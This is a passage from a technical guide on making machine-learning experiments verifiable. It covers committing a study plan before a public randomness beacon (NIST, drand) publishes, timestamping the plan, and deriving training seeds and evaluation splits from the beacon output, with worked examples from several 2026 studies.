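5. Compute Hash(S, R). The result is the master value, from which the developer derives every seed in the study.

Once the developer reveals S, anyone can look up R, repeat the calculation and compare. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the same construction to pick items from private datasets and credits it to NIST.

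### What goes wrong when a step is missing

If the developer leaves out R and derives the seeds from S alone, adding a comma to the plan gives a new set of seeds, which the developer can see before registering anything. Trying many permitted inputs until the output is favourable is called grinding. Grinding training seeds requires a training run for each attempt, but a developer can score one trained model on thousands of evaluation splits in minutes.

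Grinding works just as well if the developer includes R but registers S only after R is public. It also works if nobody recorded when S was registered, because the developer can then claim any date.

The plan must also specify one exact output. The NIST beacon publishes a value every minute, so a plan that specifies only "a value from next Tuesday" leaves 1,440 candidates, or 10.5 bits of freedom. If the scores on different splits are roughly independent, the best of 1,440 splits scores about 3.3 standard deviations above the average.

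The plan has to specify whether a missing output ends the study and, if not, which output replaces it. This rule is easy to forget, and without it a developer who dislikes the draw can claim that the download failed and use the next value. Choosing the better of two draws improves the result by 0.56 standard deviations on average.

Including S in the final hash gives each plan its own master value, so two studies that name the same beacon output get unrelated seeds, and any later change to the plan changes the seeds. Keeping S secret until R appears also protects against the beacon's operator, who can't tell which values of R would favour a plan they haven't seen. That protection disappears if the formula uses only the published hash of S, because the operator then knows every input except R.

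None of this stops a developer from registering twenty plans and revealing only the luckiest, which calls for separate safeguards.

### Committees and ballots

Engineers and election officials used this order long before anyone applied it to machine learning. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, picks the ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004) describes the method. The organiser first publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names the public sources of randomness, such as particular lottery draws. After the draws, anyone can hash the winning numbers together with a counter, divide the result by the number of volunteers left, and use the remainder to find the next member.

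There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten people from a hundred, so the sources need to supply at least 44 bits of randomness. One lottery that draws six numbers from 49 supplies 23.7 bits, so two such lotteries are enough.

Eastlake also requires the organiser to leave the published list unchanged if a volunteer turns out to be ineligible. If the draw selects that person, the organiser must skip them and continue to the next selection. Deleting the name would shorten the list and could change every selection, so an organiser who could delete names after the draw could steer the result.

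Some US states use dice to choose ballots for post-election audits. In Colorado, counties first file an inventory of their paper ballots and a hash of their electronic vote records. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to generate a 20-digit number, which has 66 bits of randomness. A program uses this number as a seed to select ballots, and auditors compare the paper ballots with the electronic records. A county that wanted to alter its records undetected would have to do so before knowing which ballots the auditors will inspect.

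Dice are easy to understand, but they require witnesses. Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues point out in *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) that physical randomness convinces people only if they can see that nobody has loaded the dice and if everyone reliably learns the result. A researcher who rolls dice alone in an office meets neither condition. Beacons let such a researcher make a public draw without gathering witnesses.

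### Proving when a plan existed

A hash identifies a document but doesn't record when it was written. Someone could write and hash a plan in June and claim that both date from January, and the hash would still match. This can matter in an honest study too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how reliably language models keep a ledger over 400 steps, with a hashed plan for each set of experiments. For one test, Serval saved the decision rule at 17:40 on 12 August 2026 but made the formal hash at 21:47, after reading the results table. That hash still verifies, but Serval disclosed the sequence and does not describe the test as pre-registered.

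Serval's evidence for the order of events is the project's history in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. Git takes the date of each version, or commit, from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any value. Uploading the history to a public site such as GitHub helps somewhat, because other people may copy it and the site can record when it arrived, but the dates that readers see still come from the author.

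With a signed timestamp, a third party records the time instead of the developer. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the developer sends a hash of the plan to a timestamping authority, often a commercial company. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the signed receipt. The plan stays private because the authority receives only its hash. Readers can check the signature offline, but they have to trust that the authority's clock was right and that the authority did not sign a false time to help the developer.

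OpenTimestamps, a free service, relies on the Bitcoin blockchain instead of a trusted authority. Its servers hash many users' hashes together in pairs, repeat until a single hash remains, and place that hash in a Bitcoin transaction. A developer keeps the few intermediate hashes that connect the plan to that transaction. Backdating the plan would mean rewriting part of the blockchain, which is extremely expensive. However, the proof is incomplete until the transaction enters a block, often hours later, and the block's timestamp can be wrong by up to about two hours.

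A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) stores a dated, read-only copy of the plan itself, which the author can keep private for a limited period. Readers have to trust the registry's operator, but the plan remains available even if the author loses it or would rather not reveal it. With the other methods, if the author never reveals the plan, readers have only a hash they can't interpret.

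| Method | Who sets the date | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | The author | Seconds | The author can enter any date |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | A timestamping authority | Seconds | The authority could sign a false time |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Hours | No full proof until the hash is in a block |
| Registry such as OSF | The registry's operator | Minutes | The operator could change or lose the record |

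A developer can timestamp the plan with two methods that fail in different ways, such as an RFC 3161 receipt for a precise time and OpenTimestamps in case the authority that issued the receipt is dishonest.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses OpenTimestamps to register ranked lists of predictions. It hashes each prediction separately with its own 16-byte random string, so its authors can reveal one without revealing the others. If they withdraw a list, its timestamp remains and they declare the withdrawal in a later registration. A developer could similarly hash a study's training settings and test questions separately, then reveal the settings while keeping the questions secret.

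Any of these records shows that the plan existed by a certain time, and nobody can compute the seeds before the beacon output R exists. The gap between those two times must be larger than the uncertainty in the clocks. A few minutes are enough with an RFC 3161 receipt, but with OpenTimestamps alone it is safer to name an output at least a day ahead.

### The NIST beacon

Ron Rivest, a cryptographer, suggested to NIST that public randomness could help in auditing voting machines, and the institute launched a prototype beacon in 2013. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the beacon's second version. The beacon publishes a record called a pulse once a minute. Each pulse contains 512 fresh random bits, a serial number, the time and a digital signature. The bits combine the output of at least two separate generators, according to NIST's *Interoperable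 Randomness Beacons*. One of NIST's generators works by detecting photons.

Each pulse contains the hash of the previous one. If NIST altered an old pulse, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next pulse, and anyone who had saved a later pulse could prove the change. In the first version, checking the link between two distant pulses required going through every pulse in between, more than two million for 2013 to 2018. The second version adds shortcuts, so fewer than 200 pulses can link any two pulses up to 50 years apart.

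To check an output, a user downloads the pulse for the named time and the one before it. The user verifies the signature with NIST's public certificate, recomputes the output from the other fields, and confirms that the pulse contains the previous pulse's hash. The beacon also generates a random number locally for each pulse and publishes the number's hash one pulse early, so the user can check that the number matches the earlier hash.

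These checks show that NIST published this pulse in this place in the sequence, but not that the bits were random. An operator could choose the bits, or generate them days ahead and pass them to a friend. The friend could then try many plans against the known R and register the best one on time, and every check would still succeed. Kelsey and colleagues use "promises" for the parts of the beacon's operation that outsiders cannot verify. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls such a beacon a single point of failure, since its owner, or anyone who breaks into the machine, could influence or predict the values.

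The worry has a precedent, because NIST also recommended Dual_EC_DRBG. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) reports that sceptics called the service "the NSANIST Randomness Beacon". The danger is remote for most machine learning studies, since NIST has little to gain from influencing their accuracy figures. It is more serious if the US government is the developer or a customer.

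The second version of the beacon requires less trust from users for two reasons. First, the operator can insert outside values into the pulses at scheduled times, and can't compute the pulses that follow until the outside value is known. Second, users can combine several beacons. Each beacon commits to its local random number a minute before revealing it, so no operator can adjust a number after seeing the others. The combined value is random if at least one beacon is run honestly. But a dishonest operator can still withhold a number, so users have to state in the plan what happens in that case.

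### drand

The drand network is run by separate organisations that together call themselves the League of Entropy. Each node holds one share of a secret signing key, and any group of nodes above a set threshold can jointly produce a signature without assembling the key in one place. In the version called quicknet, the nodes sign the current round number every three seconds, and the hash of that signature is the random output.

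The signature scheme allows only one valid signature for each message, no matter which nodes take part, so the nodes can't try several and keep the one they prefer. Karamuk and colleagues assume that the output is unpredictable as long as fewer than the threshold number of nodes collude. If enough nodes did collude, they could calculate future outputs in advance but not change them, whereas NIST could do both with its own beacon.

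A user can check an output with only the network's public key, by confirming that the signature is valid for the round number and then hashing the signature. drand offers chained schemes, in which each signature also covers the previous one, and unchained schemes such as quicknet's, in which a user can check any round on its own. Rounds follow a fixed timetable, so a plan that names a round number also fixes when the random value will be released.

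Users of drand have to trust that its member organisations are independent and protect their shares, which an outsider can judge only from the membership list. A plan can reduce this risk by using both the drand and NIST beacons. If it names a drand round that comes a minute after a NIST pulse and hashes the two outputs together with S, NIST can't choose its value to get a particular result without knowing the drand output. A corrupt majority in drand could predict drand's output but not the NIST pulse, so somebody would have to corrupt both beacons to know the master value in advance.

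### Randomness from market prices

Onofri and colleagues propose a beacon that derives its bits from trades in eleven cryptocurrencies on the exchange Binance, so it needs no generator. The beacon records a 1 when a price rises from one trade to the next, a 0 when it falls, and nothing when it stays the same. It combines the bits from all eleven markets into one string in order of time.

Price movements are partly predictable, so a thousand bits derived from them contain less than a thousand bits of randomness. The researchers estimate the randomness from the frequencies of short patterns and subtract three standard errors to be safe. If the result is below 512 bits, the beacon publishes a signed refusal instead of a value. They tested this rule on all 105,120 five-minute periods of 2025. The eleven markets together had a median of 4,232 bits and a minimum of 701. Bitcoin prices alone would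 have fallen below 512 bits in 20% of the periods.

If the beacon only hashed the string of prices, a trader could work out, shortly before a period ends, which output would follow from buying, selling or doing nothing, and pick the most useful one. The proposal therefore puts a verifiable delay function between the prices and the output. This function takes a long series of steps to compute, each dependent on the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up, but its answer is quick to check. The delay has to exceed the length of the trading period multiplied by the attacker's speed advantage, so that the market data are final before the trader can learn what a purchase would have done. Against hardware ten times faster than the beacon's own, a five-minute period needs a delay of more than 50 minutes.

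Small errors in a data feed are a second problem, because changing one bit of the input changes the hash completely. In 2009, Takoma Park, Maryland, used financial data in an election audit, and the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices from the official ones. Such errors can make a genuine output look false, and they also give a dishonest operator an excuse for a mismatch. If 20 trades might plausibly be missing from the record, the operator can choose among about a million versions of it. One proposed remedy is to have several reporters publish their readings before anyone could have finished the delay calculation. The beacon then uses the reading that a majority of them share.

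The estimate measures how random the prices look to the public, not to a large trader. Onofri and colleagues assume that no attacker controls more than a limited share of the trading. Binance is harder to guard against because it produces the record for all eleven markets. The proposal therefore removes the need to trust a beacon operator but still requires considerable trust in an exchange. NIST and drand are simpler for a training study, which needs only one draw.

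### The SPECFORM trial

The SPECFORM trial of August 2026 followed the full procedure, and its records show how hard that is. Panossian (2026) reports the trial in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…* The trial randomised prompt formats and did not train models or set training seeds, but the registration steps would be the same for a study that did, such as one on world models that took its seeds from drand.

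Panossian asked whether the layout of a prompt affects how language models turn a psychological theory into a program. One format presented the theory in prose, while the other presented the same statements as instructions under labels such as HOLD FIXED and INTERVENE. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 wrote programs for five theories, and Panossian measured whether the labelled format made the two models' programs behave more alike.

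The trial had 16 blocks, each with two slots. One random bit per block decided which slot received the labelled format, and the other slot received prose. Each slot covered both models and all five theories, so the whole trial had 320 requests. The sealed plan contained the software, the tests, the criteria for success and the rules for handling failures. It also specified a NIST pulse about two hours in the future.

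| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August, 17:33:22 | A timestamping authority signs the hash of the plan |
| 7 August, 19:28:00 | NIST publishes the named pulse, number 1,894,079 |
| 7 August, 19:32:26 | The software computes the assignment |
| 7 August, 19:54:23 | The models have answered all 320 requests |
| 8 August, 03:07:00 | Panossian seals the analysis of the first hypothesis |

The plan preceded the pulse by 1 hour and 54 minutes. The software used SHA-256 to hash a fixed label, the plan's hash and the pulse's output. The first 16 bits of the result assigned the formats, and the other 240 set the order of the requests and the anonymous names of the theories.

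The software compared the signed time in the plan's RFC 3161 receipt with the time of the pulse, and would have stopped if the plan had not been earlier. Until the pulse appeared, the software could only check NIST's server to see whether it existed. It then had one attempt to download the pulse. If that attempt had failed, the trial would have ended, and no other pulse could have been substituted.

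Readers don't have to trust this software, because they can compare the two times and recompute the assignment. Panossian also registered the plan with OpenTimestamps, but the plan and the randomness were less than two hours apart, and Bitcoin's timestamps are too imprecise to show which came first. The claim that the plan came first therefore depends on the timestamping authority.

The public draw also simplified the statistics. If the format had no effect, swapping the two labels within a block would only reverse the sign of that block's difference. Sixteen bits gave 65,536 equally likely assignments, so Panossian could compute the average difference under every one and see how unusual the actual result was, without assuming that the differences were normally distributed.

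### Three abandoned attempts and a null result

This was Panossian's fourth attempt. In the first, the program crashed on a missing file just after sealing the plan, well before the named pulse. In the second, the computer went to sleep 29 minutes before the pulse and woke after the deadline, so the software halted the attempt. In the third, the program drew its assignment and made all 320 requests, but a check then found that the next command could not run. Panossian abandoned that attempt, published its assignment and started again. Each failure has its own timestamped record, and the plan for the next attempt includes the hash of that record. According to NIST's pulse numbers, all four target times fell within three days.

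The first two failed attempts ended before any draw, so they gave Panossian nothing to select. The third ended with the assignment and the models' answers already on the computer, so selection was possible. Panossian reports that nobody computed a result from them, and the archive of 2,931 files from that attempt contains none. But the archive is Panossian's own, and it can't rule out that someone computed a result privately. A sceptic should therefore count two draws. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 9.75%.

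Panossian acknowledges two further limits. Lessons from the failed attempts could have influenced the design of the fourth. The records also cannot rule out extra model requests made outside the registered software, because OpenAI does not publicly sign its responses.

The result was null. Panossian had registered two hypotheses, one about changing a single input to the programs and one about changing two at once. Support required 108 checks to succeed, and 19 did. When Panossian tested whether one model's program for a theory could be matched to the other model's program for the same theory, the score was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance and far below the registered threshold of 0.80.

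The labelled format did improve one measure. When two inputs changed at once, it made the programs' behaviour about 40% closer in one analysis (p = 0.001). In a second analysis, which used ranks instead of raw values, the improvement was only about 7%, half the registered minimum. An author free to choose the analysis afterwards could have reported only the 40% figure. The plan required both analyses and specified the sentence Panossian had to write if any check failed, so Panossian reported that the hypothesis was not supported.

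The null result also removes most of the suspicion about the third attempt. Someone who discards a draw to get a better one wants a positive finding, and Panossian did not report one.

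## Turning one public draw into training seeds

Panossian's trial needed only 16 random bits to assign its prompt formats. A comparison of two training methods, with ten runs each and five random processes per run, needs 100 seeds. A developer can compute all of them from one beacon output.

### The derivation

The developer registers the plan, waits for the beacon output R that it names, and then works as follows:

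1. Hash the plan to get h, then hash h and R together. The result is the master value, M = SHA-256(h, R).
2. Write a label for each seed, giving the study, the arm (the method or condition under comparison), the run number and the purpose. An example is "optimiser-study | baseline | run 03 | dropout".
3. Compute SHA-256(M, label).
4. Read the first 64 bits of the result as a whole number. This is the seed.

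A developer can use the secret plan itself in place of h to keep the protection against a dishonest beacon operator described earlier.

The hash of "hello" illustrates the last step. It begins with the hexadecimal digits 2cf24dba, which are 754,077,114 in decimal. The first eight digits of the hash of "Hello" give 408,915,379, so changing the case of one letter in a label produces an unrelated seed.

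Each seed depends only on M and its own label, so the developer can do the training runs in any order or on many machines at once. If the developer instead drew the seeds one after another from a single generator, one extra draw would change every later seed.

The label has to keep its fields separate. If a program joins them without a separator, arm 1 run 12 and arm 11 run 2 both become "112" and get the same seed. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), a study of whether models' probability estimates are consistent, avoids this when shuffling answer choices by hashing a structured record with separate fields for the base seed, the example and the shuffle number.

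The plan must also specify the exact spelling of each run's label, because "run 3", "run 03" and "run_3" give different seeds and no reader would object to any of them. A developer who could choose among eight spellings after seeing R could train with each seed and report the best result, for an expected gain of 1.42 standard deviations. The safest plan includes the short program that prints the seeds, with its output for a made-up R, so that anyone can check the program before the draw.

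### What needs a seed

| Purpose | What the random numbers decide |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The value of each weight before training |
| Data order | Which examples go into each batch |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at each step |
| Augmentation | How the program crops, flips or recolours each training image |
| Sampling | Which word or action a model picks when it generates output at random |

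Each purpose needs its own seed. If weight initialization and dropout used the same seed, the generator would produce the same sequence of numbers for both, and the units that dropout switches off could depend on their initial weights.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined random number generation in machine-learning libraries as a security problem. The purposes they list also include the noise in differentially private training, but the seed for that noise can't be derived from the public draw. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it, so the seed has to stay secret permanently, which means outsiders can't check it. Bao and Bindschaedler argued that picking the best run is especially objectionable in private training, and this method can't fully rule it out there.

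### Seeds that libraries choose by default

A training program often contains several random number generators, such as Python's own, NumPy's and the deep-learning library's, and seeding one does not seed the others. If the developer forgets one, the library uses its default. Prabhu and colleagues found no consensus on these defaults. On most systems, PyTorch and NumPy take fresh randomness from the operating system. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed", while its TensorFlow version draws a number between one and a billion. JAX requires the user to supply a seed.

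A random number generator left on its default seed weakens the commitment, whether that seed is fresh for each run or fixed. If it is fresh, a developer can repeat a run under the committed seeds, get a different result each time and report the best. A fixed default is known before the plan is registered, so the developer can tune the method to it. To find forgotten generators, the developer can run a few training steps twice with one made-up master value and once with another. The first two runs should match, and every random component should change in the third.

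The seed also doesn't determine the sequence of random numbers by itself. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister algorithm on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. The plan therefore has to specify the library version and the type of hardware.

Prabhu and colleagues were mainly concerned with outside attackers. In one example, TensorFlow Federated, a system for training a shared model on many users' data, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who can guess the starting time to within ten seconds can search all of the roughly ten million possible microsecond values (23 bits) offline. A similar search of clock readings uncovered the NIST curve seeds.

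A stronger attacker alters the library itself. Earlier research showed that manipulated dropout can make a model unfair to particular classes, and that a malicious generator can produce false guarantees of robustness. The published seeds would still match the derivation, because the fault is in how the software uses them. The researchers' defence, RNGGuard, scans a library's source code for random functions and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. A dishonest developer can switch this protection off, so it is more useful to readers if the plan includes hashes of the exact software, so that they can inspect that software and repeat a run.

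### When two seeds coincide

Many programs make seeds by adding offsets to a base number. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, audited their own seeds and found that this had gone wrong. One of their formulas was

seed = 700,000 + 1,000 × model + 7 × view + repetition,

where "view" is the number of one of four summaries of a model's output. For model 0, view 0 with repetition 7 gives 700,007, and so does view 1 with repetition 0. In one benchmark, 558 seeds each served between two and four records. Another formula produced 6,400 coinciding pairs across different analyses.

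Liang and colleagues warned that their pooled counts were less independent than they looked, but did not rerun anything. They recommend deriving all random streams from a single tree, which the labelled hash also achieves. They had also found that two supposedly different trained models had identical weights, and replaced one. Hashing every finished model would expose such duplicates.

Offsets can work if the program checks them. *ev-flow* (2026), a simulator of electric-car charging, derives its random streams from one master seed and will not start if two streams accidentally share an offset.

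Two labels can also produce the same seed if the developer keeps too few bits of each hash. Some interfaces, including NumPy's older one, accept only 32-bit seeds. A set of k seeds has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2³². The chance of at least one match is about one in 3.5 million for 50 seeds, 0.3% for 5,392 seeds, and one half for about 77,000. With 64 bits, the chance for 5,392 seeds is less than one in a trillion.

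*Decision-aware validation of zero-noise extrapolation in QAOA optimization landscapes* (2026), a quantum-computing study, kept only 31 bits of each hash. In one condition, the researchers seeded a generator 1,728,000 times. The formula predicts 695 pairs of matching seeds, and they counted 693. They kept their results but no longer attach a guaranteed error rate to them, because the repeated random streams make the samples dependent.

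A plan that must use 32-bit seeds can include a rule for duplicate seeds, such as adding "b" to the second label and hashing again. Anyone can apply the rule once R is public.

### Why compared methods should share seeds

If two methods start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, much of the luck affects both and cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Suppose that each method's scores have standard deviation s, and that scores from the same seed have correlation ρ. Over n pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

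s × √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With s = 2 points and ten pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.89 points for unrelated seeds, 0.63 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.40 if ρ is 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of runs would, without any extra training.

To share a seed between methods, the developer writes "shared" in the arm field of its label. Even with a shared seed, two networks of different sizes can't have the same initial weights, but they can have the same data order.

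Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used shared seeds to measure the effect of one training example. They trained 32 small language models from scratch, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. Runs with the same seed were identical for 199 steps, which they confirmed by hashing the weights on two machines. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch. The average batch loss differed by only 0.000175 between two alternative passages, but the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard note that any two different texts would show such a consistent gap at that step, because runs with the same seed still had identical weights.

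The runs then moved apart. By the end of training, two models with the same seed were 44% as far apart in their weights as two models with different seeds. But along a straight line between their weights, the loss rose only 3% as much as it usually did between models with different seeds. The same-seed pairs differed in a single row out of 2.4 million, so methods that differ more will probably share less of the random variation in their results.

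Shared seeds also affect how many independent observations a study has. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, trained sixty systems in which copies of a small language model pass messages to each other. Five conditions shared six sets of initial weights, each with two data orders. Restricting what each copy could read raised accuracy on new combinations of operations in all twelve matched pairs, by a median of about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these pairs share only six sets of initial weights, a test that reverses the sign of each set's average difference has 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Its smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, however large the effect.

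### The world-model study

In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the full derivation in November 2026. They compared statistical tests that use a world model's predictions to detect whether actions affect what happens. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action.

Their first study of published models used DIAMOND, whose developers had released trained versions for Atari games. An emulator ran three games with random actions, carrying out the recorded actions in the active condition and unrelated ones in the null condition. The seeds generated this evaluation data and had no influence on training, because the models already existed.

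| Time on 6 November 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:27:24 | OSF records the registration |
| 06:29:00 | Scheduled time of drand round 6617184 |
| 06:32:52 | The first run starts |
| 06:34:52 | The first run ends after one unit |
| 08:04:43 | The second run starts |
| 10:20:17 | An error stops the second run after 84 units |
| 11:43:55 | The final run starts |

The plan specified the first round at least two minutes after the start of the minute in which OSF recorded the registration, without giving the round's number. This rule left the researchers no choice of round and guaranteed at least a minute between the registration and the round. The actual gap was 96 seconds. The drand chain they used publishes a value every 30 seconds and began at 15:17:30 UTC on 22 July 2020, so anyone can calculate that round 6617184 falls at 06:29:00.

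The program hashed the protocol's hash together with the round's random value to get a master value. It then derived each seed by hashing the master value with a fixed label for that seed.

The first run stopped because the program used one field name for two different log entries. The second stopped because a rounding error of 0.000000266 exceeded a limit the researchers had set too tightly. They published each correction on OSF, then restarted from the beginning with the same seeds. The final run exactly reproduced all 84 units they compared, each a stretch of play of up to 500 steps.

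The match is good evidence that the seeds had not changed. The researchers also had little to select from, because they had not computed any test result for the active condition when the second run stopped. In the final run, their main test detected the actions in all 96 active test units and raised no false alarms in 192 null units. The simplest test, which added up the evidence from every pixel, did not detect the actions in any active unit.

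A second study three days later covered two more families of released models and 5,392 units. The program took each seed from the first 32 bits of a hash. With one seed per unit, the chance that at least two seeds would be the same was about 0.3%. But the labels also distinguish several random streams within a unit, and five seeds per unit would raise the chance to 8%.

In the second study, Xu and colleagues compared copies of the drand value from two servers but did not check its digital signature. The DIAMOND program had checked only the signature's format. Panossian's software verified both the signature on the NIST pulse and the certificate behind it. Comparing two copies protects against a faulty download, but it does not prove to a reader that the value in the study's files came from drand. A reader can still check this by verifying the round against drand's public key.

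### Rules for restarting

Training runs can crash, so a plan needs a restart rule. If developers may draw new seeds after a failure, each failure gives them another chance at a good result, and disappointing early scores give them a reason to look for a fault that would justify restarting. Restarting with the same seeds removes most of that incentive, although hardware can still introduce small differences between runs.

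In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers could repeat a failed run once, with identical requests, if the requests had not caused the failure. A second failure would end the run. One repeated search reproduced every candidate prompt from the stopped attempt, including the one that had triggered the stop, and then continued to the end. The rule would be more convincing if it had been in the original plan, but the researchers added it on 27 October, a day after their first failures, when they already knew what kinds of failure it would have to cover.

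Long training runs usually resume from a saved copy, which has to include the position of each random generator. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this with an AI agent in 24 situations. Two fresh runs with the same seed always agreed. When the researchers loaded an exact copy of the saved state into a newly seeded process, the random sequence restarted from the beginning. The new process diverged from the original run in 9 situations when the agent's tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

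A developer can avoid the problem by including the number of the pass through the data in each label. A run that resumes at the start of the fourth pass then needs only its saved training state, the master value and the labels.

The plan should also say when the developer may look at results. Marincat meant to evaluate the systems only after all sixty had finished, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. Marincat disclosed this and reported no change to the design in response. Early scores still make it harder for a reader to trust any later decision to stop or repeat a run.

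### Three sources of seeds

| Source | When the developer can first train with the seeds | Remaining freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A habitual number, such as 42 | At any time | Choosing among familiar numbers, or tuning the method to one |
| A hash of the developer's own earlier document | Once that document exists | Choosing the document and the rule, and trying the seeds in private |
| A later beacon output | After the output appears | Registering several plans, or hiding unfavourable runs |

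*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* used seed 42 for its main analysis, 43 for an audit and 44 for resampling. Researchers usually don't pick such seeds to favor a result. But a developer who has compared twenty versions of a method at seed 42 has probably kept one that did well partly by luck with that seed. Reporting a run with the same seed repeats that luck, and using fresh seeds removes it.

Hashing an earlier document, as *TypedCSIP* (2026) did with its authors' previous registration, leaves authors less room to choose a number. They can still know the seeds, and try them, long before they register the new study. Only using the beacon output prevents this.

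### What grinding costs

Testing a new training seed normally costs a full run, and the price of a run varies enormously.

Marincat, an independent researcher, could train sixty systems because each fine-tuning run took little compute, adjusting only 4.3 million weights and leaving the underlying language model unchanged. Reporting the best of sixty runs of a single method would raise its score by an expected 2.3 standard deviations, or 4.6 points if the standard deviation between seeds is two points.

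Pretraining takes more computation. Each of Speck and Shepard's models had 124 million weights and trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments). By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, one run took about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 3.4 million times as many. The three-billion-weight model described earlier varied little between pretraining seeds, so nine extra runs of a 70-billion-weight model would probably gain only a fraction of a point, and few developers would pay for them.

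Evaluation can take less time than either. The second world-model study generated its 5,392 units in 8.3 hours, or one every 5.5 seconds. Researchers free to choose the seeds could have replaced an unfavourable unit almost immediately, so the beacon was worth using even though nobody trained a model.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed for grinding. If early scores predict final ones, a developer can train ten models for a tenth of the usual time and finish only the most promising, which takes the computation of 1.9 full runs instead of ten. A developer can also search for a data order with a chosen property without training at all. About one seed in a million, for instance, places three particular examples in the last 1% of the data. Prabhu and colleagues describe attacks that damage a model by changing only the order of its training data, but it is unclear how much a favourable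 order could raise a test score.

A developer who pretrains one large model and fine-tunes it many times gains most from using a public randomness beacon for fine-tuning and sampling. The plan should identify the pretrained model by its hash and derive the seeds for these later stages from the public draw. Using seed 42 for pretraining raises little suspicion, because trying seed 43 would mean paying for the whole run again.

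## Turning a public draw into an evaluation split

The master value M that supplies the training seeds can also determine which items the developer tests on. The two standard methods are hashing each item separately and shuffling the whole list. In both cases the developer registers the list of items before the beacon output exists.

### Hashing each item

The developer gives every item an identifier, such as a file name, and computes

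v = first 64 bits of SHA-256(M, "split", identifier).

Read as a whole number, v is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 up to 2⁶⁴. To hold out a share p of the data, the developer puts an item in the test set if

v < p × 2⁶⁴.

With 32-bit hashes instead of 64-bit ones, a 10% test set contains every example whose hash is below 429,496,730. For example, "Hello" hashes to 408,915,379 and goes into the test set, while "hello" hashes to 754,077,114 and stays in the training data.

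Each item enters the test set independently with probability p, so the size of the test set varies, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)) for n items. With 5,000 items and p = 10%, the test set has 500 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 21.

A developer who wants exactly 500 test items can sort the items by v and take the 500 smallest. *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) compares the values to ticket numbers called in increasing order. A larger sample always contains the smaller one, so a developer who later needs 600 test items keeps the first 500.

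### Shuffling a committed list

The other method is a Fisher-Yates shuffle, which works as follows:

1. Number the items from 1 to n in the registered order.
2. Pick a random position from 1 to n, and swap the item there with the item in position 1.
3. Pick a random position from 2 to n, and swap the item there with the item in position 2.
4. Continue until m positions are full. The items in them form the test set.

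The random positions come from hashing M with a counter. Dividing a random number by the length of the list and using the remainder as the position slightly favours some positions. For example, if the random number runs from 0 to 7 and the list has five items, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 each come up in two ways, but 3 and 4 in only one. Discarding 5, 6 and 7 and drawing again removes this bias.

The result depends on the order of the list, so the developer has to fix the order before the draw. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a paper on election audits, warns that an adversary who already knows the seed might be able to arrange the ballots so that the audit selects ones that support a dishonest outcome. Hashing has a similar weakness, since changing "hello" to "Hello" moves an item from the training data to the test set.

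### Added items, groups, duplicates and strata

The table compares the methods for a test set of about 500 items from a pool of 5,000.

| | Hash below a threshold | Smallest hashes | Shuffled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of test set | 500, give or take 21 | Exactly 500 | Exactly 500 |
| 1,000 new items join the pool | Old items stay where they were | About 83 old items leave the test set and none enter it | About 375 of the 500 test items come from the old training data |
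| Groups of related items | Hash the group's name | Hash the group's name | Shuffle the list of groups |
| Exact copies | Stay together if the developer hashes the content | Same | Can separate unless the developer removes them first |
| Strata, such as classes | Shares vary by chance | Take a fixed number from each | Shuffle each one separately |

The shuffle's 375 old training items matter because any model trained under the old split has already seen them. For this reason, Warden (2018) split the 105,829 one-second recordings of spoken words in *Speech Commands* by hashing their file names, which keeps each file in the same set from one release to the next.

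Warden's method keeps assignments stable without a beacon. But if the developer adds items after M is public, they can name each one so that it lands in the split they want. A safer rule leaves the old items in place and assigns each new batch with a later beacon output.

Related items should go into the same set because a model can recognise a speaker or document from its training data. TensorFlow's (2017) speech recognition code ignores everything after "_nohash_" in a file name, so all recordings with the same speaker's prefix go into the same set. Assigning whole speakers makes the size of the test set less predictable. Warden's collection has 2,618 speakers. If each had made the same number of recordings, the size of a 10% test set would vary by about 620 recordings when the program assigns speakers, compared with 98 when it assigns individual recordings.

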